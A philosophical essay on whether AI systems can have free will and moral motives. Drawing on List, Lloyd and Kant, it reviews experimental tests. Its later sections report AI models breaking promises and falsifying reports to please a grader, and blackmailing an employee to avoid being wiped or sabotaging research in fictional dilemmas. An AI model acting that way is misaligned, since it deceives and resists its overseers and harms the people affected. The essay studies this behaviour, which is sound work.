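The dealer's intention to be honest meets both conditions. She would have kept quiet about the gearbox without it, and as long as she had it, she would have mentioned the gearbox even if the phone had been ringing or the buyer had worn a different coat. The exact state of her brain fails the first condition. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, her brain would have been in a different state, but she would have given the same answer. List therefore thinks her intention explains her answer better than her exact brain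 state does. Similarly, an AI system has causal control if its representations of the world and its goals explain its actions better than its exact physical state does.

An experimenter can test for causal control by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the effect changes. Zhou and Ackerman did something like this using an imaginary sponsor, and found no clear sign that the models' stated preferences controlled their effort.

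List argues that we already assume alternative possibilities whenever we explain something as an agent's choice. A political scientist who explains why a voter chose one party assumes that the voter had several options, compared them in the light of her preferences, and chose on that basis. Asking why she chose that party rather than another would make no sense if there had been only one. In List's view, anyone who explains an AI system's behaviour in this way must also assume that the system has alternatives.

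List may be wrong that such explanations require the agent to have real alternatives. In an example from John Locke, a man stays in a room because he enjoys the company, unaware that someone has locked the door. His enjoyment explains why he stays rather than leaves, although he can't leave. If an explanation requires only that the agent thinks it has alternatives, List needs another argument to show that the alternatives are real.

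### How a deterministic system can have alternatives

He finds that argument in the fact that we can describe a system in more or less detail. Suppose a system can be in either of two detailed states, 1 and 2. State 1 always leads to B, and state 2 always leads to C. A less detailed description counts both 1 and 2 as the same state, A. Then:

- In detail: 1 → B and 2 → C
- In outline: A → B or C

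A system can be deterministic when we describe it in detail and indeterministic when we describe it in outline. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) argues that both descriptions are correct, and that each level of description has its own notion of what is possible. Psychologists describe people by their beliefs, desires and circumstances, and many different physical states count as the same psychological state. If some of those physical states would lead a person to lie and others would lead her to tell the truth, both are possible for her at the level of psychology. List calls this agential possibility.

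For example, developers can set a chatbot's "temperature", which controls the randomness in its choice of words, to zero, so that the same input should always produce the same output. Suppose the chatbot admits a gearbox fault when a customer types "Is the gearbox OK?" but hides it when the customer types "Is the gearbox okay?" Only one answer is possible given the exact text, but if we describe the situation by what the chatbot believes and wants and what the customer is asking, the two cases are the same and both answers are possible.

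Experiments can test whether a system has alternatives in this sense. If an experimenter asked the chatbot the same question in 500 different wordings and it told the truth every time, that would be evidence that it had no alternative at either level. However, nobody would call a chatbot free just because its honesty depended on how a word in the question was spelled. List can agree, because he also requires causal control. The agent's circumstances must leave open what it will intend, but its intention must then determine what it does.

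List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, maintains that an agent with such alternatives really can do otherwise. This is a stronger claim than the classical compatibilist's, that the dealer would have acted differently if she had wanted to. List allows that her choice may be predictable. He prefers drinks without alcohol, and his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he thinks the choice is still up to him.

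Predictable choices are a bigger problem for the two-level model than List suggests. When Martin Luther was told to reaffirm or renounce his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church, he supposedly replied that he could "do no other". Dennett took this as a free act without alternatives. List thinks Luther could have renounced his criticism, though only by abandoning his values. But suppose that every physical state compatible with Luther's values and circumstances would have led him to stand firm. Then the less detailed description also allows only one outcome. List can keep the alternative open by leaving Luther's values out of the description, but a psychologist would use those values to explain what Luther did. The same problem arises for an honest dealer, because the model gives her fewer alternatives the more firmly her character settles her answer.

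### Whether these are the right alternatives

The weather has alternatives in the same sense. A forecaster's measurements of pressure, temperature and wind are compatible with many arrangements of air molecules, only some of which lead to rain tomorrow. List answers that free will requires alternatives among which an agent can choose, and the weather has no goals or intentions. This explains why the weather isn't free, but it also means that the dealer's future is open only in the way that tomorrow's weather is. She differs from the weather in having agency and control, which a compatibilist could credit her with without mentioning alternatives.

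Incompatibilists will say that List has changed the subject. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, many of them think freedom requires the capacity to act otherwise given the same physical facts. If determinism is true, the dealer lacks this capacity. Her brain is either in a state that leads to a lie or in one that leads to the truth, even if psychology does not distinguish the two. Similarly, any of 52 cards could be on top of a pack that we describe only as "shuffled", but one particular card is already there.

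*Compatibilist libertarianism* argues that List does not address the traditional problem, and that physical information does bear on what an agent can do. List had said that one could refute him by showing that determinism at the physical level makes it impossible for agents to do otherwise. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) takes up the challenge with a simple probabilistic model that yields this result from assumptions he thinks List is committed to.

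List can reply that the pack of cards is a poor comparison, because anyone can turn over the top card, while no fact about the dealer's beliefs and desires distinguishes the two brain states. He also denies that it makes sense to ask whether the world is deterministic without specifying a level of description. His position has some merit, because what "can" means depends on context. An empty tank does not make a car dealer wrong to say that a car can do 120 miles an hour. Knowles uses this point to defend compatibilism in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* and denies that the compatibilist's kind of possibility is second-rate, although he calls List's version of the idea "questionable".

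According to *No easy compatibilism*, earlier compatibilists who claimed that people could do otherwise in a deterministic world had to deny either that the past is fixed or that the laws of nature are, which many philosophers were unwilling to accept. List seems to avoid both denials. But the dealer's brain state led her to tell the truth, so she could have lied only if that state had been different, and in a deterministic world that requires some difference in the physical past or the laws. List thinks such details are irrelevant to what a person can do, while incompatibilists think they are decisive. No experiment could settle this dispute either.

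### Chess computers, consciousness and responsibility

List would ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. He does not think a chess computer has free will, even though it seems to choose between alternatives when it compares the legal moves and makes the one its scoring rule rates highest, because we can explain its behaviour equally well by a rule that takes each board position to the next. He thinks treating human beings as choosing agents often does give a clearly better explanation, and that the same would be true of an AI system so complex that other explanations were "practically infeasible".

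Which explanations are infeasible depends on who is explaining. Saunders's scientist could predict the shoppers from physics alone, and it would be strange if his arrival took away their free will. List has two answers. First, he treats our need for an explanation only as evidence of free will, as he does with agency. Second, his argument about difference-making causes does not depend on anyone's limits. Even a scientist who knew the state of every neuron would be wrong to think that the dealer's answer depended on that exact state.

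The second answer makes it harder to exclude the chess computer. Changing the scoring rule would change the computer's moves, but replacing a chip with an equivalent one would not. The scoring rule therefore seems to be a difference-making cause. List concedes in a footnote that the supposedly simpler explanation might have to include the scoring rule to specify the next position, in which case it would not have eliminated choice. He also allows that free will may come in degrees, so he could say that the chess computer has a very limited form of it.

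As List defines free will, a system could in principle have it without experiencing anything, or have experiences without controlling anything. His three conditions describe what an observer could find out about a system, whereas consciousness concerns what things are like for the system itself. Human beings and other complex animals may have both, but List thinks this is a fact about those animals and not part of what free will means. He also distinguishes free will from the *experience* of free will, which someone might have even if free will were an illusion.

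He thinks responsibility requires the capacity for moral thought as well as free will. Great apes plausibly have free will, in his view, but non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought. The chatbot might therefore be free to lie without being to blame for lying.

### Whether a system must be able to revise its goals

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (*Philosophy of Science*, Tehran, 2026) argues that List's conditions describe only what it calls functional autonomy, the ability to pursue fixed goals flexibly without ongoing human direction. Strong free will also requires the ability to revise one's ultimate goals in light of one's values, and moral responsibility requires sensitivity to norms and the ability to reflect on reasons as well. The paper holds that current AI systems have functional autonomy at most, and warns that if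 we call them free, developers will escape blame by claiming that the system made the decision.

List's distinction between free will and responsibility answers much of this warning. A developer who proved that a chatbot had free will would not have shown that it was responsible for anything. Even if it were responsible, the developer could share the blame, as someone who trains an accomplice does. The warning is a reason to use the phrase "free will" carefully, since many people associate it with blame, but not evidence about what the chatbot can do.

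The paper also draws on the philosopher Robert Kane, who thinks a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends. The chatbot got its goals from its developers, so it is not the ultimate source of them. List thinks no one can control everything that shaped them, and the paper replies that this avoids the issue. But people also get their first goals from their genes and upbringing, so getting its goals from elsewhere cannot be enough to make a system unfree.

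The ability to revise goals is a better criterion. Experimenters could begin to test it by giving a system a long-term goal, letting it discover that pursuing the goal harms people it otherwise tries to help, and seeing whether it gives up the goal or only changes its methods. However, the system would have to judge the goal by some value it already had. If that value also came from its developers, Kane's objection would apply again, as it would to a person who revised her goals using values learned from her parents.

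The paper's other arguments are less convincing. It criticises List for denying that higher-level states cause anything, but his third condition requires them to. It also claims that a system can revise its goals in the relevant way only if it is conscious and can feel emotions such as guilt, because caring about values involves feeling. A system that gave up a harmful goal without feeling anything would still have revised it, and the paper needs to explain why that revision should not count.

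### Whether language model agents already qualify

List set out what free will in an AI system would require, without trying to settle whether any current system has it. The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025) that agents built on language models already meet all three conditions. These agents combine a language model with components for memory, planning and action. They set themselves goals, break them down into plans, and adjust their tactics in response to the results.

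His two examples are Voyager, a real agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he explains that we can only observe such things from the outside. He thinks that if we can understand something's behaviour only by assuming it makes free choices, we must conclude that it has free will. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he considers the two cases broadly representative of the language model agents available at the time.

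Martela calls this "functional free will" and contrasts it with "physical free will", in which a system's intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect. He does not claim that Voyager has physical free will or is conscious. List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but rejects the distinction because it suggests that functional free will is a lesser version of something else. List holds that free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind.

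Spitenik is imaginary, so it can illustrate the conditions but cannot be evidence that any existing system meets them. Voyager is better evidence, but Martela makes the strong claim that the best and only viable explanation of its behaviour involves goals, alternatives and intentions. Supporting that claim would require comparing this explanation with good rivals, as Orseau and his colleagues did for their moving triangle.

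List's counterfactuals suggest a more direct test. If an agent keeps its plan as written text, an experimenter could secretly replace "build a shelter" with "look for iron" and see whether the agent starts looking for iron. She could also keep the plan fixed and change details that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the nearby sheep. If the agent's actions followed the plan in both cases, the plan would be a difference-making cause. If the agent went on building a shelter after the swap, the written plan would be a poor guide to what controls it.

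Martela accepts that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Aalto University reports that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the AI agent, but Martela told ZME Science that the developer still carries the main responsibility. He compared an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. We blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner should already have trained it or kept it away from children. If this comparison holds, Voyager has only the kind of free will a dog has, which is much less than the dealer needs to deserve blame for a lie.

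### Testing for reasons and for real options

In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) tried to test whether language models have free will in the compatibilist sense. Porter set the temperature to zero to remove randomness, gave the models moral dilemmas, and then added details such as a personal relationship or social pressure. Porter predicted that a model with free will would adjust its judgements to these details and correct inconsistencies when asked to reconsider. The hypothesis would be false if the model's decisions never changed. Porter reports that the models did adjust their choices, and concludes that they showed features of moral agency that fit this definition of free will.

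A change of mind is weak evidence of responding to reasons, because something else might have caused it. If the dealer decided to lie after her manager pressured her, she would be adjusting to a new circumstance, but we would not think her freer than a colleague who kept telling the truth. A better test would include details that should change the judgement and details that should not, and check whether the model could tell them apart. Porter also requires a model to experience psychological discomfort when its decisions conflict, but correcting a contradiction does not show that it feels any.

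Paul Verschure, a neuroscientist, wants a test to look inside the system. Verschure (2026), in *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, argues that free will consists of six capacities of control. A responsible agent can model possible actions without carrying them out, acts from needs of its own, generates more than one real option, and governs itself by norms that it holds as its own. It also keeps its commitments over time and recognises its actions as its own. His companion paper, *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* (2026), represents the process that leads to an action as:

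(*Ξ*, *ξ*\*, *a*) = CESP(*Ψ*, *u*)

Here *Ψ* is the agent's internal state and *u* is its input from its body and surroundings. CESP is a process that generates candidate courses of action, selects one and checks it before releasing it. Its outputs are the set of candidates *Ξ*, the candidate *ξ*\* to which the agent commits itself, and the action *a*. Verschure defines freedom as the degree to which an act is the course the agent's own process committed it to.

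His proposed test disturbs each capacity in turn. If the capacity is real, an internal quantity associated with it must change before the behaviour does. This could expose a chatbot that settled on its answer immediately and then wrote a convincing story about the alternatives it had supposedly weighed, because disturbing those alternatives would not change its answer. On this account, a system also has no real options if its candidates are just noise.

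Verschure's test improves on asking what we need to assume to explain a system, because two systems that behave alike might differ in whether they generate and compare options. But the test depends on his theory, which he presents as a candidate that the test could help to assess. A system that weighed options by a quite different process might fail. Passing would not satisfy an incompatibilist either, because Verschure holds that the process that generates the options is deterministic.

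### Lloyd's test and the limits of self-prediction

In Alan Turing's original test, a computer tries to convince human questioners that it is human. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, proposes a test that a system gives to itself. It consists of four questions:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I make my decisions using recursive reasoning?
3. Can I model and simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
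4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

A decider is anything that takes in the information needed for a decision, processes it and issues the decision. Recursive reasoning is any reasoning that a digital computer could in principle simulate. If a system truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth, Lloyd thinks it is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat is a decider, but it is too simple to model itself. A computer's operating system does much better on the test, because it has to allocate memory and processing time to itself as well as to other programs, and it can't predict its decisions before it has done the calculation.

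The fourth question rests on a mathematical result, which Lloyd proves by adapting a standard argument from computer science:

1. List every program that answers yes-or-no questions within a time limit *T*, counting silence as no, and number both the programs and the questions.
2. Suppose that some method could work out, also within *T*, how any program on the list will answer any question.
3. Then we could write a contrarian program. Given question *k*, it works out how program *k* will answer question *k*, and gives the opposite answer.
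4. The contrarian also finishes within *T*, so it is on the list itself, with some number *g*.
5. Given question *g*, it must give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no such method exists.

Any general method of predicting decisions must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide. Lloyd uses the same kind of argument to show that a decider cannot in general predict its own decision faster than it can make it. With no time limit, the result is stronger, because no method can always determine whether a decider will reach a decision at all. These results hold whether or not the decider is deterministic.

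The words "in general" matter because the proof shows that no method works for every decision, but many decisions may still be easy to predict. For years Lloyd had lunch with his wife at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, studied the menu for a long time, and ordered the half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but she always knew what he would order. So Lloyd goes too far when he writes that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. The proof rules out only the claim that one can predict *all* one's decisions, and an honest dealer may know that she will tell the next buyer the truth.

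Passing the test does not show that a system is free, and Lloyd doesn't claim that it does. A compatibilist can say that Lloyd's result justifies a central feature of free will, and an incompatibilist can say that it explains why we have the illusion of free will. Passing doesn't even prove that a system believes it is free, because, as Lloyd points out, someone could build a simple device that answers yes, yes, yes and no to any four questions. The chatbot might give the same answers because it learned from text in which people had answered similar questions. Truthful answers would show only that a system cannot always predict itself, so even a sceptic about free will such as Pereboom could truthfully pass.

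### Lloyd's test and the idea of freedom

Lloyd's result resembles Kant's claim that a rational being must act under the idea of freedom. Both are about how a decision looks to whoever makes it, both apply even if determinism is true, and neither shows that anyone is free. But Lloyd's result is about not knowing what one will decide, while Kant's claim is about taking one's judgement to rest on reasons rather than on outside influence. Either can occur without the other. A man may be unable to predict when he will next sneeze, but he doesn't regard his sneeze as resting on reasons. A dealer who knows that she will tell the truth must still, according to Kant, regard her reasons as the basis of her decision.

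Lloyd's claim is also weaker than Kant's. He thinks a system that passes his test will *probably* believe that it is free, but it could pass without believing this and not contradict itself. Kant thinks a rational being *must* take itself to be free when it judges, so he would say that Pereboom acts under the idea of freedom even while arguing against free will. Kant also uses this idea to place rational beings under the moral law, whereas an operating system would not acquire duties by passing Lloyd's test.

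Lloyd's test has more in common with Kapitan's account of deliberation. In that account, Nadia can choose between flavours because nothing she believes settles which one she will have. Lloyd proves that no decider, human or artificial, could remove all such uncertainty about itself. But Kapitan also requires Nadia to presume that she will get the flavour she chooses, and none of Lloyd's four questions covers anything like this presumption. A system could therefore pass Lloyd's test while believing, like Betty with her two buttons, that its conclusions make no difference to what it does.

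## Tests of moral judgement and moral motive

A system could meet List's conditions and pass Lloyd's test without any grasp of right and wrong. To find out whether it is a moral agent, we also have to ask whether it can judge what is right and whether that judgement ever moves it to act. Kant separates these questions in his advice on teaching morality, where he says a pupil should first learn to ask whether an action agrees with the moral law, and then whether the person did it for the sake of the law (5:159). The second question is much harder to answer, even about people.

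### The honest shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers, even children, the same prices as everyone else (4:397). A shopkeeper with a lot of trade profits from keeping fixed prices, so his fairness gives us no reason to think that he acts from duty. Kant supposes that he acts out of self-interest.

Kant thinks the motive is even harder to identify when someone directly enjoys doing what duty requires. Some people like making others happy, and he says that their kindness deserves praise but has no moral worth (4:398). He then imagines that one of these people suffers a grief that leaves him with no feeling for anyone else's troubles. If the man still makes himself help others, he acts from duty. The example makes better sense as a way of isolating a motive than as a claim that enjoying a good deed spoils it. While the man's sympathy lasts,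 nobody can tell whether he would have helped without it.

The same reasoning shows why a shopkeeper's ordinary sales are poor evidence of his motive. Suppose that a dutiful shopkeeper and a merely prudent one would each charge the fair price 95 per cent of the time when other customers are listening. Even a thousand fair sales would not help an observer tell which kind of shopkeeper this is. Now suppose a child who is leaving town for good comes in alone, and that the dutiful shopkeeper would charge her fairly with a probability of 0.9 and the prudent one with a probability of 0.3. If the odds that he is dutiful were even before, a single fair sale raises them to 3 to 1, and three such sales raise them to 27 to 1.

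Kant claims that experience cannot establish with complete certainty a single case in which someone acted purely from duty (4:407). Even when we examine ourselves as closely as we can and find nothing except duty that could have moved us to make a great sacrifice, he says, a secret impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. Kant's grieving man, for example, may have helped others because he wanted to think well of himself or get out of the house.

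This argument doesn't depend on things in themselves. Each test can rule out a particular selfish motive, such as the hope of repeat business, but there is always another that nobody has thought of. That is a good argument against certainty, though evidence could still make a moral motive probable. Kant would allow less, because he thought that acting from duty requires transcendental freedom, and that nothing we observe makes such freedom even slightly probable. But evidence can help to show whether the thought "this would be a lie" affects what the dealer says, since that is a question about her psychology. No test of motives addresses the separate question of whether a free ground lies behind that thought.

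Kant was not troubled by the possibility that nobody has ever acted from duty. Friends ought to be sincere, he says, even if there has never been a sincere friend (4:408). The moral law concerns what ought to happen, so a record of how people have acted can't refute it, although that record could matter a great deal to someone deciding whom to trust.

### Kant's chemist

Kant thought one kind of moral experiment was possible. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he writes that the philosopher, like a chemist, "can at any time make an experiment with every man's practical reason" (5:92). When a chemist adds an alkali to a solution of lime in hydrochloric acid, the acid leaves the lime and combines with the alkali, and the lime sinks to the bottom. Similarly, the philosopher takes someone who might be willing to lie for gain and reminds him of the moral law, which shows him how worthless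 a liar is. His reason then abandons the advantage and sides with truthfulness. He can still see what he would have gained by lying, but separately from what he ought to do.

In another example, Kant imagines telling a ten-year-old boy a story about an honest man (5:155–156). Powerful people offer the man gifts and high rank to join in slandering an innocent woman, such as Anne Boleyn, and he refuses. Then his friends desert him, his relatives threaten to disinherit him, and his prince threatens him with prison and death. Finally his family, facing poverty, begs him to give in. Kant expects the boy to move from approval to admiration, amazement, and finally veneration and a wish to be such a man himself. The story removes the man's selfish reasons for honesty one by one, which is what the shopkeeper's case needed. But the storyteller stipulates that the man stands firm, so only the boy's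 reaction can be observed.

Both experiments therefore test judgement. Kant says so in a parenthesis, explaining that the man's reason abandons the advantage "in forming a judgement of what ought to be done". A dealer could pass by agreeing that lying about a gearbox is contemptible, and then lie about one. The experiment can show that, unlike a cat, she distinguishes what is right from what is to her advantage.

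It is also hard to see how the experiment could go against Kant. He runs it on a man who is otherwise honest, or who imagines himself in an honest man's place. If someone insists that a profitable lie is fine, Kant can say that he hasn't really put himself in that place. A fairer version would use people of all kinds and count how many separate duty from advantage. It would also include cases in which the two coincide, to check that people weren't just condemning whatever was profitable.

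### The moral Turing test

A chatbot can easily pass Kant's experiment, since it can explain at length why a profitable lie is wrong. In 2000 the philosophers Colin Allen and Gary Varner, with Jason Zinser, proposed a moral Turing test, which restricts the conversation in Turing's original test to morality. If the questioners can't identify the machine better than chance, it counts as a moral agent by this standard. The test's advantage is that nobody has to settle which ethical theory is correct before using it.

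Allen and his co-authors recognised that talking well about morality differs from behaving well. They considered a version of the test in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine actually did, with identifying details removed. But a machine might fail this version because it consistently behaved better than a person. They therefore suggested a comparative test, in which judges say whether one of the two is less moral, and the machine passes if they don't rate it below the human. This standard is low if the human is dishonest.

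Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object that the test rewards imitation and is not enough to evaluate the ethics of what an autonomous system does. A con man may speak movingly about honesty. They prefer verification, in which engineers design the system to be transparent and to represent explicitly the norms behind its decisions, so that others can check them. This would work well for a hospital robot that runs on a list of rules, but it is harder to apply to a language model, which contains no such list. Even when a system has one, someone would need to check that the listed norms control what it does, just as they would need to check that a Minecraft agent's written plan controls its actions.

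The test still has defenders, including Bohn, who argues for it in *The Moral Turing Test*. Diane Proudfoot replied in 2024, and Bohn answered her the following year. A defender can fairly point out that we also judge other people only by their words and deeds. But we usually see people's deeds over many years, including some that require sacrifice. In the conversational test, a machine can give good answers without sacrificing anything, just as Kant's shopkeeper could pass without ever making a fair sale.

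Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran versions of both tests on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model and now long surpassed. They took ten descriptions of bad behaviour, some morally wrong and some merely unconventional, and collected short explanations of why each act was or wasn't wrong. In one description, a man holds a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. A student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man whether or not he pulled the trigger, while GPT-4 cited the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy.

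The human explanations came from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, and Aharoni and colleagues used the best answer to each question. They asked GPT-4 to keep its answers short, but these still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' answers. Of the 299 American adults who completed the survey, the researchers kept the 286 who passed attention checks. Participants first compared the two explanations of each act without knowing that a computer had written one of them. They then learned this and guessed which one it had written.

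GPT-4 passed the comparative test because participants rated its explanations higher on almost every measure, including how virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy the author seemed. It failed the identification test because participants recognised the computer's explanations more often than chance. The researchers had expected them to do no better than chance, and suggest that people may have recognised GPT-4 partly because it wrote better.

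This is good evidence that people admired what GPT-4 wrote, and its success is more impressive because it was compared with the best student answers. But the participants couldn't ask it questions, and they judged an author's virtue from a few sentences about someone else's crime. Newer models would probably do even better, but that would be equally weak evidence about whether any of them acts on what it writes.

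### Noticing what matters

Most evaluations of moral judgement in language models use prepared scenarios that make the moral issue obvious. For a car dealer, the hard part may be noticing the issue without being told. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a cheerful advertisement for a car and attaches forty pages of service records, one of which mentions a gearbox fault. The chatbot could know all about honesty and still not notice that the request raises a question about it.

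Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), in *Crocodile Tears*, treat moral sensitivity as one part of what they call ethical-moral intelligence, along with expertise, coherence and transparency. They test models' moral sensitivity with a tragic trade-off, a choice in which every option gives up something that people think nobody should have to give up. A hospital with one donor liver and two dying children faces such a choice. If two doctors both gave the liver to the younger child, a test that scored only their decisions would score both doctors the same, even if only one of them recognised that they had also failed the older child.

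Tragic trade-offs therefore test something that correct verdicts alone do not show. They also make imitation a bigger problem, as the title *Crocodile Tears* suggests. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of anguished doctors can describe anguish whether or not the loss of the second child affects anything else it does. One could check by giving it a chance to act on the loss, for example by seeing whether it keeps looking for another liver unprompted.

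### Separating motives that usually coincide

*Passing the Moral Turing Test* describes a shopkeeper-like agent in a simple simulated world that learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. The agent illustrates a proposal to use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to study human morality and build moral machines. Kant would object to the trade-off itself, because for him duty is not something to weigh against any amount of money. Suppose such an agent valued a fair sale as much as fifty dollars. It would deal fairly when cheating earned it forty and cheat when cheating earned it sixty. But an observer who never saw it offered more than forty dollars could not know that it would cheat for sixty.

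Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a hidden motive of this kind in language models. Developers often train a model by having an automatic grader score its outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that learned either one behaves the same way, just as the dutiful and the prudent shopkeeper do when others are watching.

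The researchers distinguish the two by changing what a model believes about the grader:

1. They make two copies of the model.
2. They train one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which imply that the grader prefers one thing and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite.
3. They train the other copy on documents that imply the reverse.
4. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

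If *R* is how often a copy does the thing in question, the result is:

gap = *R*(grader for, leadership against) − *R*(grader against, leadership for)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Two features of the design also matter for the shopkeeper. First, the researchers change the model's beliefs through training instead of telling it what the grader wants. When they told models, some recognised a test and chose whatever they thought would make a good impression. Similarly, a shopkeeper who suspects that the child is an inspector will charge her the fair price. Second, the researchers always set two authorities against each other. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want the same style, and adopted it. In the same way, a shopkeeper who learns that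 fair prices are profitable may infer that his customers like them, and charge fair prices for the customers' sake.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose motives they had instilled themselves. They trained one version of an open model to please the grader, another to please the users and a third to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly over the users. The researchers think they trained this version less successfully than the others. That may be right, but the method has only partly passed its clearest test.

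They then studied stages of a training run for OpenAI's model o3 that concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but can then finish its work only by using it. When the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When the documents implied the reverse, it did so 9 per cent of the time. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

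The late version broke its promise almost 87 per cent of the time before it had read any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted the task finished hardly changed its behaviour, but a copy that believed the grader wanted honesty broke its promise only 9 per cent of the time. An observer who had seen only that copy might have thought it fairly honest. Comparing the copies gives much better evidence about a motive than any number of conversations about promising. Nobody could get this evidence about a human shopkeeper, because we can't copy him and persuade one copy that honesty pays and the other that it doesn't.

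The design measures only which authority has more influence, so a model that cared equally about both would have the same gap of zero as a model that cared about neither. It also doesn't show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the documents might alter more than the intended beliefs, and that the growing gap comes from a single training run.

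A more important limit is that the opposite result would not have established a moral motive either. If the late version had kept its promise whenever the leadership wanted honesty, whatever the grader rewarded, it might have been obeying the leadership. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices because his employer insists on them isn't acting from duty either. The researchers would still have considered this a good result, because they wanted to know whether models follow their developers' intentions. To look for a moral motive, one would need to test whether a third copy kept its promise even when it believed *both* authorities wanted the task finished.

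If honesty persisted without a reward, other motives would still have to be ruled out, such as a wish to please the supervisor. Tests of motive are therefore better at exposing a bad motive than at confirming a good one. A single condition in which honesty disappears can show that it depended on a reward, but honesty in twenty conditions shows only that it didn't depend on the twenty things the experimenter varied. Kant's claim that we can't be certain a motive is good therefore still holds, but he gave no reason to think that twenty conditions provide no better evidence than one.

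### Whether moral training carries over

Testers can make those conditions more varied by putting a system in situations unlike any in its training. A car dealer trained to be honest about gearboxes may still lie about mileage. If she is honest about both, and about a dent nobody mentioned to her, she has probably learned something more general than a rule about gearboxes.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the moral behaviour of Claude, the language model made by their company, Anthropic. Earlier versions had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads emails showing that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over the three dilemmas.

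The researchers first trained the system on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. They then used new examples in which the AI also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The AI resisted the temptation in both sets, so the improvement must have come from something else in the examples, probably the reasons the AI gave.

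In the training set least similar to the test, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. Training on this advice worked as well as training on a set 28 times as large made up of near-copies of the test, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on the near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

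This result fits Kant's view that imitation has no place in morality, and that examples serve only to encourage us by showing that what the law commands is possible (4:409). However, Claude learned from examples in every case, and the better ones showed people or systems giving reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also specify that the model's reasoning means the explanation it writes for the user. The experiments show that training on good explanations leads to better conduct, but not that the model's own explanation guides its conduct on a given occasion.

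Behaviour that carries over to new cases is evidence against a narrow habit, but motives other than moral ones can also produce it. A dealer who wants to please her manager will be honest about gearboxes, mileage and dents if she thinks he wants her to be. Højmark et al. expect reward-seeking to spread because working out what the grader wants is useful in almost any task. A more informative test would combine the two studies by taking the model trained on advice, teaching one copy that its grader rewards blackmail and another that its grader punishes it, and checking whether both still refuse to blackmail.

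### Whether a trained motive can be the system's own

If the model passed this combined test, someone might still object that its honesty belongs to Anthropic, which instilled it. This resembles Kane's objection to goals that come from developers, and it applies equally to the dealer, whose parents may have instilled her honesty through praise, pocket money and punishment.

Philosophers disagree about how much the origin of a motive matters. Harry Frankfurt held that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it, however she came to have it. Alfred Mele replied with the case of Beth, a philosopher whose dean wants her to work as hard as her colleague Ann. While Beth sleeps, brainwashers give her Ann's values. She wakes up devoted to her work and entirely happy about it, but her devotion doesn't seem to be her own in the way that Ann's is. Mele's example suggests that origin matters,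 but not that all training is like brainwashing, since Ann also got her values from somewhere.

Beth's case seems wrong because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess the new values and destroyed the old values she might have used to assess them. Good parents also give a child values before she can assess them, because there is no other way to start, but they teach her to assess them. On this view, a trained motive is a system's own to the extent that the system can revise its goals, an ability that people also have in different degrees. That ability might not amount to autonomy in Kant's sense, and some people think that programming rules out autonomy altogether.

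Kant allows that a moral teacher may first have to attract an uneducated or degraded mind with its own advantage, or frighten it with the prospect of loss (5:152). He calls these methods "leading-strings", after the straps that kept toddlers upright while they learned to walk. Once these methods have had some effect, the teacher must present the pure moral motive. So a reward at the beginning doesn't prevent a person from acting from duty later, provided that she stops acting for the reward. The late version of o3 seems never to have stopped acting for the reward.

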